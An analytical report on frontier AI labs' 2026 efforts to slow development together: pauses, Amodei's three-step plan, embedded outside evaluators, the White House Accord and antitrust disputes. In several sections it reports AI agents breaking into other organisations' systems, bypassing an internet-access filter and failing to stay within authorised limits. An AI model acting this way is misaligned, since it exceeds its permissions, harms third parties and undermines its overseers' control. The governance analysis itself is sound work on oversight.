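A clause that depends on rivals' conduct is of limited use to a lab that cannot observe that conduct, and at present labs often cannot. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI said it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep to comparable standards. A better trigger would be a finding by independent testers that a named model can do specified dangerous things and lacks a specified safeguard.

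Advance notice would give the other lab a chance to correct the fault. If a lab announced that it would drop a safeguard in 60 days unless a rival adopted it, the rival could keep the safeguard in force at both labs by adopting it. If the lab announced the change only after making it, the rival would have less reason to adopt the safeguard, since the lab might not change back. The clause should therefore commit the lab to restore the safeguard once the rival has adopted it.

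Anthropic has taken some steps towards an outside judge. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trust's members, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, also approve the outside reviewers. These reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company either, and they have 30 days to publish their comments. But Anthropic only has to use them when the trust asks for a review, or when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. Even then, the reviewers cannot stop a release. A panel that could veto the use of the competitor clause would be a much stronger safeguard, without affecting the lab's other decisions.

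Law is beginning to enforce some of these promises. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European code. The California law requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and explain major changes within 30 days of making them. The state can fine a company that breaks its framework, but each company writes its own, so a lab that has reserved the right to relax its safeguards whenever it believes it has lost its lead could do so without breaking its framework.

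## The attempts to slow down together in 2026

In 2026 the frontier labs had to act on promises like these. Systems they were testing broke into other organisations' computers, their employees asked for a way to slow the whole industry, and several of their leaders said they agreed. Because restraint is easy to announce, an announcement is better evidence of cooperation if the firm gives something up, if rivals can observe the restraint, and if they respond with restraint of their own.

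### Pauses after accidents

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.) METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

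Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

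On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a filter on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI authorised it to do.

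The companies lost training time during these pauses, and OpenAI gave up a planned product launch. Rivals could read the announcements and METR's independent account of the July attack. But each company was repairing its own failure. OpenAI had reason to do so whatever its rivals did, because a lab that cannot control its agents may lose customers or face lawsuits. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic's pause also followed its own incidents, so it does not show that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI's restraint.

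A pause for repairs ends when the company thinks it has fixed the problem, even if its rivals are still racing. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run.

### A conditional offer and a request for tools

Anthropic had offered a different kind of restraint in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the company supported a pause in AI development if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. The offer resembles an assurance contract, and it required nothing of Anthropic unless the others accepted. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses it as a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. That may well be true of an offer that depends on labs in several countries,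 although it showed those labs what Anthropic would want in return for pausing.

Employees of the frontier labs made a more modest request in July. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatures in one version, and the think tank IFP later counted more than 1,300. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

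The letter asked for the ability to slow down later, so signing it did not commit anyone to slow down now. Most signers spoke only for themselves, though Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company. The letter may still have helped by showing each lab that senior people at its rivals were worried too. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

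### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on labs to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, equally hard to control, could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

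Amodei urged every lab to behave as if the attack had happened to it, much as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island.

His proposal lets training continue but gives labs time to make their models safe and lets outsiders confirm that they have. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn how dangerous ones might behave. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes that using an extra year or two for this work could greatly reduce the risk.

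The essay sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each lab gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, partly because of antitrust law.
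3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Governments could begin the third step by banning narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought that agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

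Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting outsiders watch. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this is different from slowing down, and that every part of the plan that would slow Anthropic depended on someone else. The objection is correct, but it is sensible to start with outside monitoring, because a rival that cannot check whether Anthropic has slowed down has little reason to do the same.

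### What the other leaders endorsed

The heads of three other labs replied within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

| Leader | Reply | Specific commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and welcomed federal safety standards | To give outside evaluators employee-like access |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |
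| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work | None |

None of them named a speed or a date. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His version would barely slow the race inside the labs. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

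Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That could delay a large source of money, but a private company can train models as fast as a public one.

The second step soon ran into difficulty. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Altman had already said OpenAI did not need a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. That was probably true of using outside evaluators, but an agreement among competitors to limit their speed carries more legal risk. The third step has so far produced only the US-China dialogue and incident notices, neither of which limits the speed of AI development.

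Of the 2026 attempts, Altman's pledge on evaluators came closest to reciprocal restraint. Anthropic made a specific concession, and OpenAI, its main rival, promised to match it the same day. Outsiders can now compare what the two companies delivered.

### What the evaluators can see

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. It draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

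| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Offices, company computers and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague | If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
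| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models | Among other things, the internal messaging system |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can object in public | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, and must confirm what employees said unless Apollo can prove it independently |

OpenAI's programme is narrower than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the radio station that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Employees can reveal problems an outsider would not think to look for. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also lets assessors ask to speak to other employees.

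Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what Amodei described, but it applies fully only to METR. CNA describes three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets. Mowshowitz similarly attributes the gap between the pledges and the results partly to the wish of even well-meaning labs to protect their intellectual property.

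The disputes over publication suggest that the labs saw drawbacks to it. Rivals can see the terms and will be able to read the reports. OpenAI followed Anthropic two months later with a weaker version, which is some evidence that one lab's example can raise standards at another. But Anthropic's influence is hard to separate from the White House's, because by November OpenAI was also presenting its programme as a way to meet a commitment to the government.

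These arrangements do not yet verify a slowdown, because neither lab has agreed to a limit on its speed that the evaluators could check. METR works at both companies, but its team inside Anthropic keeps its work separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This separation protects secrets, but if labs later wanted to make their own restraint depend on their rivals', they would have to let evaluators share across companies at least whether each lab had kept its limit.

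### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Each company agreed to

- monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into other systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work and fix any problems
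- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- give an independent committee of its board responsibility for overseeing the work.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and share good practice. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how auditors should test the controls. The Accord leaves open the possibility that these steps could become law, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

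The Accord doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI, so labs could offset part of the benefit by speeding up, as they do in Gan's model.

The companies set dates at a White House meeting on 3 December, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. By 31 December 2026 they are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge how much the auditor can inspect, especially since each company sets its own minimum standards.

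The Accord is the broadest of the year's agreements among American firms. Google and Meta both signed it, although neither joined the Paris call. All six companies signed together, so none had to move first. They probably all agreed because the Accord required little that they found burdensome. The leading labs, for instance, had already brought in outside testers for some of their models.

More demanding rules could follow. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force was created on 4 October, so its report is due at the start of February, just after the last of the companies' deadlines.

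### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. No particular incident had caused the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

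Anthropic is using the time to protect its next model from theft and improve how that model behaves. It has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It is holding back general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

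Anthropic is postponing training on its own, not to fix a problem after an accident, and regardless of what rivals do. It has not bound itself, because it can start training whenever it likes.

Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research runs continue and should recover some of the lost time, but not all. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, and warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

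Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but MSCI was adding them to its stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise therefore does not show what investors thought of the delay.

Rivals have to rely mostly on Anthropic's word. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see training begin. The prospectus gives the claim some weight because a false statement there could have legal consequences. METR's staff inside Anthropic may also be able to confirm the dates.

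Anthropic has also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to help build more capable ones. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides what qualifies. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the rule delays each improvement in their tools by two weeks.

OpenAI responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, but it is too early to say whether rivals will slow down. Even if they do, as in the Chicago model, they need time to change their plans, and only a few days had passed by the meeting of 3 December.

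### Has the pace changed?

Public releases show little sign of a general slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The main exceptions are OpenAI's shelved model and Anthropic's hold on new frontier releases. But labs must have begun work on most of these models before September, so the release dates are weak evidence of how the labs responded to the essay.

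Better evidence comes from a METR study of Anthropic, separate from the work of its embedded evaluators. METR had access to internal data between 12 August and 29 October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

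At that speed, a six-week delay does not restore the old pace. Even if Anthropic made no progress during those weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks did before. METR finished its study before Amodei announced the delay, so its figures cannot show whether Anthropic has slowed down since.

The study also shows why releases are a poor measure of pace. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress had not accelerated. If a lab withholds a model from the public but keeps using it for research, its lead may be growing while it appears to rivals to be holding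 back. Secret leads of this kind undermine pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, so labs that hold back releases also need to report their internal progress.

METR's finding also matters for Anthropic's policy on "highly capable" models, which covers those that have doubled the pace of AI progress. If AI is responsible for 80 percent of a doubling in speed, it has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. That is just short of the threshold, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already. Even if it has, Anthropic's commitments to delay would depend on its competitors.

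Outsiders cannot settle this question themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, since publishing methods for faster research could make the race worse. An inspector could avoid the problem by reporting how fast a lab is moving without revealing its methods.

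Spending shows no sign of a slowdown either. Anthropic raised about $81 billion from its public share sale in November. In late September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Neither figure proves that the companies are going faster, because they also need money to serve customers and improve security. Labs order chips and data centres long in advance, so a decision to slow down in September might not affect their spending for a year or more.

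Outsiders have nothing comparable to METR's study of Anthropic for the other labs. Google could be holding back a stronger model while it improves its safeguards, or it could be using a stronger model to build the next one. Its four releases are consistent with both. To tell the difference, a rival would need to know when Google starts its large training runs and how much of its computing power it uses to make models more capable.

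## Requests for regulation and antitrust relief, and the charge of self-interest

Labs that cannot check on one another can ask a government to bind them all. Several have done so, and critics say these labs really want protection from competitors. The labs' positions on actual bills help to test that charge, because a bill specifies whom it covers and what burdens it would place on them.

### Statements and bills

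In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. A year later California's legislature considered a milder bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company, xAI.

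Anthropic first asked for changes to California's SB 1047, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered only the most expensive models.

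SB 1047's requirements fell on the leading labs, so the bill would have done little to help a lab hamper small competitors. Most of the leading labs fought it, which suggests that they saw it mainly as a burden on themselves. OpenAI's preference for a federal law was reasonable for a company that might otherwise face 50 different state laws. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable law, so OpenAI gave up nothing by stating that preference.

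The labs were more supportive of weaker bills. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, the transparency law that Newsom signed in September 2025. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. In December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after amendments that brought it close to the California law. OpenAI and Anthropic then both expressed support for it while asking for federal rules.

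Both state laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's support for exempting smaller developers counts against the theory that it wants to raise rivals' costs. However, SB 53 mostly requires what Anthropic already did voluntarily, so the company gave up little by endorsing it.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers who chose certification would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. A lab could support such a bill for the legal protection alone. The certifiers would also have had a commercial reason to be lenient, since developers could choose among them.

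Political spending shows a sharper division. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, so the campaign was not formally OpenAI's, but legislators who heard OpenAI praise the act could reasonably wonder whether to believe the praise or the donation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A donation of that size is harder to dismiss than a public statement, although a company seeking a law to protect its own business might spend the same amount.

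On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. President Trump was then against regulation, so OpenAI was unlikely to face a stricter federal law soon. But Democratic candidates were campaigning for one, and according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Democrats won back control of Congress in November. A national law might also replace stricter state laws. OpenAI's position will be easier to judge when it has to support or oppose a particular federal bill with penalties.

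### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. As the law firm Holland & Knight explains, courts apply this prohibition only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A lab that slows down alone has made no agreement, so section 1 does not apply to it.

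An agreement to slow AI development could count as a restriction on output, which is normally illegal *per se* when its only purpose is to limit production. The labs would answer that they were preventing a catastrophe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

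Joint safety work therefore ranges from fairly safe to very risky in law:

| What the labs agree to do | Effect on competition | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | Small, if the reports leave out prices, customers and release plans | Usually lawful |
| Adopt common test standards | Can exclude a competitor if the leaders write tests that suit their own models | Usually lawful if the process is open and each lab decides how to use the results |
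| Release no model that fails a joint threshold | Delays some products | Uncertain, and dependent on how closely the threshold follows a specific danger |
| Limit training speed | Directly slows the improvement of every lab's products | Risky, and possibly illegal *per se* |

Sharing incident reports has the best legal precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law exempted such sharing from antitrust law. An analysis on Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover talks about the pace of development, models' capabilities or release dates.

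A common test restricts labs more when they agree on what must follow from a bad result. Five labs that run the same test for hacking ability can each still decide whether to release their own model. If they also agree not to release any model that fails, they have jointly given up a decision they used to compete on. Amodei's proposal includes checkpoints of this kind, as well as possible limits on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI.

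Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains why the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection. The act puts qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, whereas a successful antitrust plaintiff can otherwise collect three times the loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not help with a joint pause. If an unlawful slowdown cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each, the loss after a year would be $240 million and the labs would owe $720 million. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow pauses tied to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review.

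The government's old guidelines on collaboration would not have helped much either. In them, the Justice Department and the FTC promised not to challenge collaborations whose members had a combined market share of no more than 20 percent, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The leading labs almost certainly have more. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026.

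These rules discourage the conditional promises that suit an assurance game. A firm faces the least antitrust risk if it holds back whatever the others do, but few firms have reason to do that. A firm may lawfully decide to slow down after seeing a competitor do so, since courts do not treat similar conduct alone as an agreement, but an exchange of conditional promises is much closer to one. Felstead finds the same problem in OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance.

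### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but need not take part in the labs' discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

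Both companies could be right, because they were partly discussing different acts. Labs probably don't need a waiver to exchange test methods, but agreeing to a joint limit on speed without one is legally dangerous. Officials largely left this distinction unresolved in their answers.

The Indian Express reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said he was giving a personal opinion, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Former officials Lina Khan of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department also saw no need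 for an exemption. Kanter said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, but he did not think firms had to coordinate to make their products safe.

None of them said that competitors could lawfully agree to slow down. A lab could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department views a specific plan. That would be a sensible first step for incident reports or shared tests. But only Congress can create a real exemption. A letter or policy statement governs only what the agencies will do, so consumers and states can still sue, and a court may find the guidance persuasive but does not have to follow it.

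Congress may be unwilling to grant an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies one (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than a waiver for certain conversations.

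In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts on a panel also rejected a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One objected even to letting officials weigh safety against lost competition, because this might violate the 1978 decision and would invite other industries to seek the same treatment for their own causes. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the developers had shown they would not act safely on their own.

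That last suggestion avoids most of the antitrust problem. If Congress set a speed limit, labs could obey it without agreeing among themselves. Competitors may also lobby together for such a law. In *Pennington*, the mining case that Salop and Scheffman discuss, the Supreme Court protected joint efforts to influence public officials even when their purpose is to eliminate competition. A waiver might still be useful because labs could negotiate a limit faster than Congress could write one, but the labs would then be setting their own limit.

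### The consumers' lawsuit

The lawsuit that four consumers filed on 18 September, *Buist v. Anthropic*, tests how little can count as an agreement. As Stan describes it, the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating and saw the legal risk. They want triple damages and an order to stop.

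The plaintiffs do not claim the safety concerns are false. According to Huamani, they accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to rivals agreeing on restraint, which they say reduces the value of paid subscriptions. They argue that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument is close to the principle of the engineers' case.

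The plaintiffs' case has factual problems. Among the rivals' replies, only Altman's contained a specific promise, to admit outside evaluators, and that doesn't limit any company's output. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, which is hard without clear signs of a general slowdown. A firmer agreement would have done more for safety, but it would also have strengthened the lawsuit.

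SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, which would take the dispute out of court. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October. By 16 November the judge had denied the request to separate, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The case was still a proposed class action, so the four plaintiffs did not yet represent other subscribers.

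On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. Relying on California's unfair competition law, they argue that the companies endanger public health. The labs also face a lawsuit that accuses them of agreeing to slow down. If the nonprofits won, the court's order would bind all five companies to a common rule without any agreement between them.

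### The charge of protecting the leaders

The critics' argument does not depend on the labs being insincere. Suppose four leading labs each spend $20 billion a year on training, mostly to avoid falling behind one another. If they all agree to halve that spending, each saves $10 billion a year without losing customers to the others, whether or not AI is dangerous.

An antitrust exemption would let the leaders agree to stop competing with one another. Such an agreement would normally fail because a newcomer could train a better model and take their customers, but regulation could prevent that by making entry expensive. Ferguson therefore objects to the two requests together, saying the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging".

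Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called Amodei's plan the latest effort by Silicon Valley's leading companies to shape regulation. He wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" could not write the rules for such an important technology. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

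Even technical standards can give leading companies power over others. *The "Safety" Cartel*, an article on the commentary site aicentral, observes that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences when a competitor's model can pass it. The article also points to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members get exclusive access to a model that Anthropic describes as far more capable than any public one. Security may be a good reason to restrict such a model, but members still gain an advantage over other companies.

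Gomez has an interest in this too, because Cohere would probably gain if larger competitors lost influence. He may still be right, and he is not against safety rules in general, since Cohere signed the Paris call for outside testing. His objection is strongest when the leading firms negotiate in private, and it barely applies to a law that a legislature debates in public.

### When a rule serves both profit and safety

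A rule can make a lab richer and still reduce danger. In the invented example, the four labs delay the dangerous models by halving their training, whatever their reasons. A regulator who rejected every rule that benefits the firms backing it would reject most rules that firms could be persuaded to support.

The lobbying record does not fully fit the charge of self-interest either. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have bound the leading firms, and the laws that Anthropic and OpenAI later supported spare small developers from the main duties. President Trump made the opposite criticism to Ferguson's, asking why the leading firms would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Still, the labs have mostly supported rules that place little burden on them, and none of the state laws limits how fast they develop AI. The record is therefore weak evidence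 that they would accept a burdensome rule for safety.

The details of a proposed rule would reveal more:

| Feature | A rule aimed at danger | A rule that protects the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers near the frontier, and others only as they approach it | Every developer, however small the risk |
| Author | A public body that hears smaller firms and outside experts | The leading labs |
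| Limit | The same ceiling for everyone | A freeze that preserves each lab's lead |
| Tests | Published methods, independent testers and a right of appeal | Tests that the leaders run or own |
| Information | Reports go to an independent body that removes commercial details | Labs tell one another their release plans |
| Duration | Expires unless new evidence of danger justifies renewal | No end date |
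| Money saved | Goes to safety work or to the public | Stays with the labs |

These features can conflict with safety. Published tests help newcomers prepare, but they also let a developer train a model to pass without making it safer, so the testers would have to keep some questions secret. An expiry date prevents a temporary pause from becoming a permanent cartel, but labs might spend its final months preparing to race.

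The last feature is the most direct test of motive. If each of the four labs had to put its $10 billion in savings into safety research or pay it to the government, the limit would no longer raise their profits by cutting their costs. They could still gain if it kept newcomers out or prevented a disaster. If the rule also had a common ceiling and let newcomers catch up, preventing a disaster would be the main benefit left. No lab has yet had to say whether it would accept a limit on those terms.
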